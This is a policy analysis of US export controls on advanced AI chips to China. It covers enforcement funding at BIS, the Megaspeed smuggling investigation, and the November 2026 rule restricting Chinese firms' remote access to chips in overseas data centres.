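In the example, the buyer still gets all 100,000 chips if any of the routes becomes $7,000 more expensive. A private company might buy fewer as the price rises, but a government that considers the chips essential could pay. The imaginary buyer's $1.6 billion is about 3 per cent of the $52.7 billion that, according to Steinfeld, the American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided for the domestic semiconductor industry. Marshall would answer that even a rich government then has less to spend on other things, but the amounts have to be large before that matters.

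Some of the extra money also stays in China. When a Chinese AI company pays a premium to a Chinese broker, the broker gains what the company loses. China as a whole loses only the part that goes abroad or pays for people and equipment that could have done something else.

The premium could also push buyers towards Huawei, which was Sacks's objection to strict controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* regards China's national effort to end its reliance on Western semiconductor technology as more important than smuggling. A companion piece, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026.

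FDD replies that Beijing has been investing heavily in chips since 2014, well before the American controls. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also rejects the claim that controls have backfired, and says the apparent acceleration of China's chip industry is misleading. TrendForce's figure doesn't settle the argument, because the domestic share rises both when imports fall and when Chinese factories produce more.

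### Costs at home

The ratio should include all the defender's costs, as Britain's retired battleships show. Suppose the government spends $10 million to make the $12,000 route more expensive, and this adds $350 million to the buyer's costs. The ratio is 35. If American firms also lose $100 million in sales and compliance costs, the ratio falls to about 3. A control with a lower ratio based on government spending alone could then be the better choice if it costs firms little.

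According to Asia Society, critics say the controls have reduced American chipmakers' revenue and research capacity and provoked China to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. Asia Society names its own analyst Paul Triolo among these critics and says his proposals would in effect restore the pre-2022 policy. Triolo makes a milder case in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, where he still considers export controls an important tool but wants clearer definitions, thresholds that change with the industry and better coordination.

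FDD Action (2026) dismisses the argument about research money on the grounds that computing power is a sellers' market. If chipmakers can sell everything they make to American and allied customers, losing China costs them little. This answer is good while chips are scarce but would weaken if supply caught up with demand. It also doesn't address retaliation, which can hurt firms that never sold chips to China. Kasai (2020), reviewing the American debate, notes that Mahnken warned in 2014 that the United States was becoming the side on which China imposed costs.

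### What the delay is worth

Defenders of the controls often care more about time than money. FDD says that the United States can use the delay to expand allied supplies of components, tighten enforcement and deploy AI faster than China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the policy aims to slow Chinese AI and gain time for the United States, but argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Both can be right, since controls could slow China without stopping it. They disagree mainly about whether the time gained is worth the drawbacks.

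The answer depends partly on how close AI developers are to systems far more capable than people. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for controls on advanced chips depends on this. If such systems are near, a few months could decide which country gets them first. If they are far off, China has time to catch up, and the lost sales and retaliation matter more. Andre warns that every advantage is temporary, and that how long it lasts depends on the opponent's ability and willingness to respond.

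The control that costs the buyer the most money can also differ from the one that causes the most delay. Suppose the capacities in the example are yearly. The routes can then carry 170,000 chips a year in total, and the buyer wants 100,000. If officials closed both the $5,000 and the $12,000 routes, the buyer would pay $3 billion extra instead of $1.6 billion but would still get all 100,000 chips within the year. If they closed only the $30,000 route, the buyer could get 70,000 chips in the first year and would need about five more months for the rest.

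Partly closing the $30,000 route might achieve nothing. The buyer uses only 30,000 of its 100,000 places, so officials could remove the other 70,000 without delaying any chips. Anyone who compared controls by what a little more spending would achieve would see no gain from cutting this route's capacity and would put the money elsewhere, even if a larger effort on this route would cause the longest delay.

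## The case for enforcing the export rules that exist

Of the four options, export enforcement has the cost that is easiest to estimate, because BIS must tell Congress each year how much money it wants and how it would spend it. Enforcement requires no chip redesign and no extra effort from AI developers. Supporters say that existing rules forbid most of what smugglers do, and that Congress has never funded enough staff to enforce them. Critics reply that investigators have found plenty of evidence, and that their superiors have failed to act on it.

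### From licence to blacklist

Anyone who wants to export a controlled chip first applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. Engineers and analysts examine the chip, the buyer and the intended use, and other departments such as Defense and Energy comment. BIS then refuses the application or approves it, sometimes with conditions. In 2025 BIS handled about 30,500 applications for goods of all kinds, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

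The exporter then ships the goods, declaring what they are and who will receive them. Officers can detain or seize a shipment that looks suspicious. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, BIS counted 705 detentions and 232 seizures.

Smugglers often rely on diversion, which begins with a sale that looks lawful. The chips go to a company in a country where American rules allow the sale, then on to someone who could not have bought them directly. In what BIS calls the largest chip-smuggling case ever, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. The co-founder denies the charges.

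BIS looks for diversion with end-use checks. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Officers vetted a buyer before shipment in 54 of these checks, and in the other 1,786 they went to see whether the goods had arrived and stayed. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

A failed check, a tip or an odd pattern in trade records can start an investigation. Agents ask sellers for their sales records, interview people and, if the evidence is strong enough, pursue a penalty. BIS can itself impose a civil penalty of up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher. It has to work with federal prosecutors to bring criminal charges, and a conviction can carry up to 20 years in prison.

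BIS can also put a company on the Entity List without waiting for a conviction, and the listing binds every seller. A seller can drop a customer on its own, as Nvidia did in June 2025 when it put the Singapore company Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative opinion site RedState, stresses the difference between Nvidia's own ban and a federal one.

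### What BIS has asked for

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the trade lawyer Torres (2026). The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that most of the increase would go to its enforcement unit (Kessler 2026). The figures for 2024 come from the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*.

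| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| BIS posts | 585 | about 629 | 1,077 |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit's posts | 247 | 299 | 669 |

The 1,077 posts in BIS's request for FY 2027 are the bureau's total, although Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* treats them all as new. Kessler listed 370 new posts in enforcement and 38 for specialised engineers, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) quotes a request for another 40 to work on tariffs. That makes 448 new posts and leaves 629 existing ones, which is plausible for a bureau that had 585 in 2024. BIS also gave a total a year earlier, when it requested "830 positions", 245 more than it had.

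The 370 enforcement posts would be 290 agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 23 support staff (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). BIS also wants to raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, and the arithmetic implies that the 40 added posts are among the 370.

The Senate Appropriations Committee has recommended $414.2 million for BIS, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This is $35.8 million less than the administration requested, but it would still provide more than four-fifths of the requested increase. BIS will receive this amount only if the House and Senate pass the same bill and the president signs it. For 2026, the administration requested $112 million more than the 2024 level, and Congress provided only $44 million of that increase,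 according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the new increase.

### The case for paying

BIS agents have more work than they can do. In its 2026 budget request, the bureau reported an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent, far more than at comparable agencies. RedState, citing an article in The Atlantic, puts the number of special agents at fewer than 200, which implies roughly 5,000 cases in total. Adding 290 agents would reduce the average to about 11 cases each if the total stayed the same. Kessler told Congress that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

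The shortage has been worse abroad. In mid-2025, a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia (Dorsey, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, Heritage Foundation, 2025). BIS had 12 officers abroad at the time, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Kessler put the number at 25 a year later. Officers abroad made about 1,600 checks in fiscal 2025, or between 65 and 135 each, depending on whether their average number that year was closer to 25 or 12. At the lower rate, 40 more officers would add about 2,600 checks a year.

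More checks and agents raise the cost of smuggling mainly by increasing risk. An intermediary who is more likely to lose a shipment or go to prison will demand a higher fee, and the Chinese buyer pays it. Kessler wants an extra $179 million a year for the enforcement unit. To add at least that much to buyers' costs, the extra enforcement would have to raise the price of each smuggled chip by between $220 and $1,230, if Epoch's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is right. That is a small increase for a leading AI chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. This calculation also attributes the whole budget increase to chip smuggling, although BIS agents also pursue people who illegally export guns and aircraft parts.

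Other controls depend on the same people. The November rule on remote access will produce reports and licence applications for BIS staff to examine. If chips could report their location, inspectors would know better which sites to visit, but someone would still have to visit them. Enforcement therefore supports more than one control, and counting only the servers that agents seize would understate its value.

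### Why record fines do not show less smuggling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a simpler argument for the money when he told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, testified in February that his unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, which together come to over three times its cost. By calendar year, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

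Few of the largest penalties involved smuggled AI chips. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for exporting chip-design software to companies on the Entity List, nearly nine-tenths of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties, according to *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, accounted for $252 million of that. These are serious cases, but they involve large American companies that are easy to find, keep financial records and can pay.

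The criminal convictions are just as mixed. BIS counted 65 people and companies convicted in fiscal 2025, and its list includes a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy, firearms for Mexico and false export papers for stolen vehicles. A joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments in mid-November 2026 is better evidence about chips. It lists 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Even that number is a better measure of what prosecutors have found than of what got through.

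Fines can rise because agents catch a larger share of smugglers or because there is more smuggling. Only the share caught would show whether enforcement is working, and nobody can calculate it while estimates of total smuggling vary more than fivefold. Fines also arrive late, since an investigation can take years.

Treating fines as a measure of success at all is risky. A unit that has to justify its budget with revenue has a reason to pursue a large manufacturer that can pay over a small intermediary abroad that may move many more chips but has no assets an American court can reach.

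### Megaspeed, and the dispute over money and will

The main objection to spending more is that BIS hasn't used the people and powers it already has. Megaspeed is the best-known example. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* describes records according to which the company bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 neither department had announced charges against it.

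In their joint statement, the departments said Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales. The next month, agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) treats this as a model of how such inquiries develop, from a request for records to an overseas check to a criminal case.

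However, BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit and during a public scandal. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said four agencies had wanted the company listed for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. In the joint statement, it defended the investigation and credited its own monitoring for the early suspicions, but did not explain the delay in listing the company.

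There could be a good reason for delay, because a listing warns the suspect. RedState, citing The New York Times, reported that the Justice Department had asked Commerce agents to pause their work. But a listing would have told Megaspeed little new, since agents had already interviewed its chief executive and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the company went on buying chips after Nvidia's ban, and asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. If he is right, a prompt listing would have stopped sales that Nvidia's ban did not. Even the eventual listing may not stop them all, since a trade expert told The Atlantic that its wording could leave Megaspeed access to many types of AI chip.

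Singapore has complained too. Its authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, and two people familiar with the case said Washington's cooperation was limited.

BIS added no one to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, according to Federal Register records described in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The last full-year gap was in 2008. BIS had added 142 entities in 2025 before it stopped, so the pause looks like a decision rather than the result of a staff shortage.

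Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and now works at the think tank CSIS, offers an explanation in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*. She says policy became incoherent after President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea in October 2025, because officials could not tell whether the White House wanted tighter security or more trade. If she is right, hiring agents would not have helped.

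The most serious allegation is that senior officials stopped cases. Four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly halted in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. One said there were 50 or 60 investigations and that officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Lutnick called the claims of interference "completely false". The sources are anonymous and some have left the department, so their claims need supporting documents. The Super Micro case is consistent with either account. A former official says that the case began at BIS and that agents don't normally bring in a partner unless they are stuck, while BIS describes itself as a co-leader of a landmark investigation.

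Lutnick also used some of the bureau's agents as bodyguards, according to The Atlantic. Former officials said that three or four at a time typically served on his security detail after members of his regular detail quit. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* reports that Commerce told the magazine it had "temporarily detailed" some agents when Lutnick faced the most credible threats in the department's history, and that it had increased the number of agents. The episode is better evidence about priorities than about lost capacity, because four agents are only about 2 per cent of the force. At the average load, though, they would have had about 100 cases.

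Staff departures probably did more damage. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled staff left in 18 months, including specialists in chips and diversion. Matthew Borman, who had worked in the department for over 30 years, and Eileen Albanese, who ran its national security controls office, left soon after Lutnick arrived. Commerce did not respond to CBS News about the departures, but BIS claims "a major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" in its annual report. Both accounts may be accurate, since BIS could have hired agents while losing engineers. In 2025, GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan even though its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

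In an August survey by the US-China Business Council, 95 per cent of 31 American firms selling to China reported licence delays, and the council's president said that some cases had waited more than a year. Current and former employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every application. BIS says that it processed applications in 62 days on average in 2025, compared with 60 in 2024 and a legal benchmark of 90, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The figures are not directly comparable, because the BIS average covers processed applications for every destination, while the survey covers firms in the China trade, including those still waiting for an answer. BIS also says that its predecessors approved licences too easily, so it would count some of the extra scrutiny as an improvement.

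Critics also say that BIS has neglected its due-diligence rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule, issued in January 2025, treats the most advanced chips as controlled unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, so foundries must find out who is really ordering them. FDD (2026) complained in June that new guidance on chip exports mentioned no renewed enforcement, including of due-diligence duties on chip producers. BIS lists the rule in its annual report, but the major cases it describes there concern software, equipment and servers. This is weak evidence of neglect, since an investigation of a foundry could easily take longer than the rule has existed. BIS prefers to point to its licence requirement for equipment going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China.

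The strongest independent evidence comes from the Commerce Department's inspector general. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) reviewed checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong and concluded in June 2026 that BIS "has not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls there. BIS agreed with the audit's recommendations, according to *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026). An earlier audit of exports to Russia and Belarus (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) found weaknesses in how BIS chose risky shipments to check, recorded the results and completed cases. BIS accepted four of that audit's six recommendations.

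The present leadership is not solely responsible for the problems these audits found. The Russia audit covered fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the inspector general announced the China audit in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. On 20 November 2026, the same office opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. That evaluation should be more informative about the disputed cases.

### What more money can and cannot buy

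A chip-smuggling case goes through several steps, and the slowest one limits how many cases BIS can finish. Suppose agents can complete 100 investigations a year but senior officials decide only 40. Doubling the number of agents would still produce 40 decisions. If agents could complete only 30 investigations, hiring more agents would increase the number of decisions. Reported caseloads suggested that BIS had too few investigators in 2025. The long halt in listings suggests that by 2026 decisions had become the slowest step, at least for companies connected with Nvidia.

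Money can pay for more checks in South-East Asia, analysts to sort leads, engineers who can testify about a chip's performance, and replacements for old computer systems. Dorsey says that BIS relies on some systems that date from 2006 and 2008, and better software could flag suspicious trade patterns automatically. Extra funds would do less to solve the problem the auditors found in how BIS chooses its checks, because even 4,000 checks could reveal little if they covered the wrong shipments.

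More funding cannot make a Commerce secretary sign a listing, and the Megaspeed listing required no new funding. Congress could act directly, for example by setting a deadline for Commerce to answer when several agencies propose a company for the Entity List, or by barring the use of investigators as bodyguards. RedState argues that lawmakers should find out how many agents Commerce reassigned, and for how long, before they approve any more.

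Poor leadership is still a weak reason to refuse the money altogether. New agents need years of experience before they can run a complicated case, and many who join in 2027 will still be there after the present secretary leaves. Prosecutors can also take up a case that has stalled at Commerce, as CBS News's sources say they did. But someone choosing between BIS and another control for the next $10 million should expect a lower return from agents while listings and penalties depend on a few reluctant officials.

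### Whistleblowers and stronger penalties

Two changes would cost much less than 290 agents. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. Diversion usually involves salespeople, warehouse staff and accountants, who can see that an order makes no sense when an inspector on an annual visit cannot. If the share were a tenth, a tip that led to a penalty the size of Cadence's would earn its source $9.5 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career.

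The reward would come out of money the government would not otherwise have collected. But tips create work, and agents already had 19 unexamined or partly examined leads each in 2025. A reward scheme would attract bad tips as well as good ones, so it would work best if some of the new analysts worked on it. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass lapses in January.

Larger fines would also cost little. Peters has asked Congress to raise the maximum fine under the export control law, and Sheppard Mullin notes that he wants to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. A seller who cares only about money will be put off if the fine multiplied by the chance of a penalty is greater than the gain from the illegal sale. If the gain is 20 per cent of the sale's value and the fine is twice the value, the chance of a penalty has to be more than 10 per cent. If the fine were four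 times the value, the chance would only have to be more than 5 per cent. Without the larger fine, BIS would have to double the chance of a penalty to get the same effect.

Peters compared the current maximum with the law on arms exports, which he said allows about $1.2 million per transaction. That is higher than the current maximum only for transactions worth less than about $600,000, because the current rules allow a fine of twice the transaction's value. A large shipment of AI servers is worth far more than $600,000. The Applied Materials case is a better argument for changing the maximum, because the company paid the most that BIS could legally fine it.

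Higher fines deter companies that expect to exist in five years. A front company can close and leave the fine unpaid, so only prison sentences, seizures or a prompt listing will affect the people behind it.

### Enforcement without guidance

Stricter enforcement also burdens honest exporters. They have to screen customers, keep records and decide in doubtful cases whether a sale is legal, all of which costs less if BIS tells them what it expects. In *Mind the Gap*, a paper for CSIS, Powers (2026) writes that the department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes ways to keep the resulting burden manageable. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also describes less public engagement and slower licensing since the start of 2025, which it attributes partly to staff turnover and the shutdown.

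Sheppard Mullin complains that BIS plans to spend none of its proposed budget increase on the licence backlog or on guidance. The 38 engineers in the request would assess technology and licence requirements, but mainly to support enforcement cases. The firm also cites reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss applications informally. An exporter who can't get an answer may refuse a lawful sale to be safe, and an American company then loses revenue without any chips being kept from China. Or the exporter may go ahead without knowing whether the sale is legal.

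Small distributors have a harder time than Nvidia. Legal 500 advises them to prepare for investigators to examine their sales through a supplier's records, and warns that a supplier can cut them off without any government notice. Varian's standard of due care, which penalises only those who fall below a common minimum, makes sense only if companies know what the minimum is. If they don't, they could also argue in court that BIS never told them what it was.

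BIS disputes the claim that it doesn't talk to exporters. Its exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase could mean that the office has become more helpful, or that more exporters are unsure what the rules require.

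## The case for closing remote access to chips

Even a fully staffed BIS can enforce only the rules it has, and until November 2026 those rules mostly let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

### Barred from buying, free to rent

The ban on buying was already broad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS restated this in May 2026 to clear up doubts created when the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that sorted countries into tiers.

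Export controls did not cover renting chips remotely because BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity sends its customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, in a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that Americans who knowingly helped to train AI models for Chinese companies might need its authorisation.

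Data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In early 2025 Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought a lot of it served ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese companies. He also named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. Patel gave no chip counts, so his remarks are better evidence of how much capacity operators built than of how much Chinese companies used.

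Megaspeed, a Singapore company and a suspect in the smuggling investigation, also rents computing power to Chinese customers from chips in South-East Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia, as Tang reports. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). That is well below the $13 billion maximum in the records CBS News described, though the two accounts may cover different periods or products. Even the lower figure would pay for about 120,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. Nobody has published how many of them Megaspeed rented out, so its purchases show how large a single operator could become but are not a reliable measure of lawful renting.

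Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented those chips abroad or bought smuggled ones.

### Why supporters would start here

While renting was legal, agents had nothing to investigate and no shipments to seize, however many of them Congress funded. According to an article in National Law Review, there was little reason to divert chips into China when a data centre in a neighbouring country could apparently supply the same computing power legally. Renting is also faster than smuggling because the building, power supply and servers are already in place. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that renting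 would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, against 7 per cent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

A rule against renting remote access to chips costs the Treasury little. Officials can write it with the staff they have and leave the daily checking to companies, whereas BIS wants an extra $179 million a year for its enforcement unit.

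Closing remote access can also affect chips that have already left the United States. An operator in Malaysia or Indonesia can disconnect a customer the same day, and has reason to comply because it will want Nvidia's next generation of chips. However, Chinese companies had some warning. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November that they were trying to secure overseas capacity before a rule arrived.

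### How the November rule works

BIS released the interim final rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies must already comply, although the public can comment until mid-January. The rule controls renting indirectly, by requiring suppliers to get a licence before they send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain places. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes three such requirements.

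| Where the chips are going | When the supplier needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in any foreign country | If the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, if the supplier reports it |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Whatever the chips are for | Recipients with an American headquarters or parent, if the supplier reports monthly |
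| United Arab Emirates | Whatever the chips are for | Deals involving only organisations that Washington has approved in advance |

"Chinese companies" here means those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The first requirement also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. Total processing performance (TPP) is the BIS measure of a chip's computing power. The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips that the data centre makes available to such companies.

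Twelve million TPP is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip. The count is the same for the H200 because TPP ignores its faster memory. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

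Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 10,000 H100s and rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The developer has access to about 48 million TPP, four times the threshold, so anyone supplying more chips to that data centre would need a licence. If the company cut the contract to 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP, this requirement would no longer apply, though the company would still need a licence for new chips because it is in Malaysia.

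The operator couldn't avoid the threshold by spreading 3,000 chips over five connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network, as one. But a developer who rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 in total and might stay below the threshold at each one. Chips scattered this way are awkward for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. They would be more useful for running finished models, where each site can answer different users.

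A data centre might also take on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats this change as a new transfer of the chips inside the country, for which the owner or operator needs authorisation. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

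The narrow exception for recommender systems covers software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that a system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose which videos people see, but would need a different arrangement for a chatbot. A data centre's operator may struggle to tell the two uses apart, since the same chips can do both.

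BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. The requirement also lets BIS ask, before any shipment to a non-American company, who will use the computing power. An earlier rule had already given the Emirates separate, more favourable terms.

### Was renting ever lawful?

BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule requires a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS says this has always included chips that a Chinese company buys indirectly and chips in a data centre where it remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

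National Law Review's toaster article ridicules this as a surprise to businesses that thought they were complying. Earlier BIS advice on computing services gave them some reason to think so. BIS would probably find it hard to punish a data centre for relying on that advice, but voluntary reports would give investigators useful information about who rented what.

The new interpretation may also explain why Nvidia told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports. That isn't enough to satisfy the new rule, because a 10,000-chip data centre could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 chips to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold.

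### A law that would cover renting itself

The November rule works through exports, and a chip in a Virginia data centre has not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents it appears to fall outside the new requirement. The rule is also weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants, because Greenberg Traurig says existing providers who miss the deadline face future export restrictions, which matter most to companies that plan to expand. WilmerHale says BIS does not identify which specific prohibition these 90-day licences would exempt an operator from.

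The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to any item under American export rules, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, whether or not anyone had shipped the item. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but it has not become law. It is not among the chip bills in the defence package, so it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it separately.

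WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has authority for every part of the November rule without such a law. BIS itself lobbied for the act, apparently because it thought it needed the power. A data centre could therefore argue in court that BIS may control chips but not the service of renting them out. BIS would reply that it is still controlling chips, since each licence concerns their export or transfer. That reply is stronger for new shipments than for servers that arrived years ago, so a new law would help most with the older servers.

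Much of the effect of any such law would depend on how it defines what it covers. If Congress covered only companies that sell "cloud services", a Chinese developer might lease a whole building of servers instead, or pay the operator to train a model and then collect the weights. The November rule avoids this problem by covering computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and leaves "remote access" undefined. Lawmakers could use similar wording.

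### Customers behind other customers

A Chinese developer can hide behind a subsidiary with a neutral name, a reseller in a third country or a start-up that rents the chips on its behalf. BIS tried to anticipate this by counting indirect access towards the threshold and requiring data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. Exporters must obtain information about these checks and keep records of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS's January rule on H200s, had already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of licences.

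Previously a chip seller could avoid trouble by not asking who would use its chips. Under the presumption, an operator's failure to say who will use them counts against the seller. False answers are harder to deal with, because the exporter wants the sale, the operator wants the rent, and both depend on documents from a customer who may be lying. An operator who fears lost rent more than penalties, Varian's least willing participant, has little reason to check the customer closely.

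Physical evidence could help inspectors find rented capacity that data centre operators leave off their customer lists. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could use power bills to estimate roughly how many chips are running and compare that with the customer lists, although the bills don't identify who is using the chips.

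Stricter checks can also be too broad. Holland & Knight reports that the rule covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train or help train AI models for Chinese companies, or supply models to them. A European start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and licenses its model to a Chinese carmaker might therefore cause legal trouble for its data centre, even though the carmaker never uses the chips. A careful operator may drop such customers rather than ask a lawyer about each one.

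### Who will read the reports

The rule takes government staff time, which calling it cheap leaves out. BIS must judge licence applications case by case, read monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five countries, and decide which data centres to investigate. The reports list every party and its parent company, the chip model, the quantity and the date. The licensing officers and agents who do this work are already overstretched and also handle smuggling.

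BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, rather than by BIS itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen that happen before. WilmerHale sees it as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. If Commerce's leaders were reluctant, they can weaken the rule by investigating few data centres, which would be harder for Congress to notice than a refusal to issue it.

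Supporters can partly answer the concern about staffing. Operators may not serve large Chinese customers without a licence, so a shortage of licensing officers at BIS would tend to make the rule stricter, since honest operators would have to wait for approval. Too few investigators would still weaken the rule, because dishonest operators would keep renting to these customers without a licence. BIS could make the most of a few investigators by concentrating on operators with very large clusters, which need a lot of power and have few possible owners.

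### The cost to American firms and their rivals

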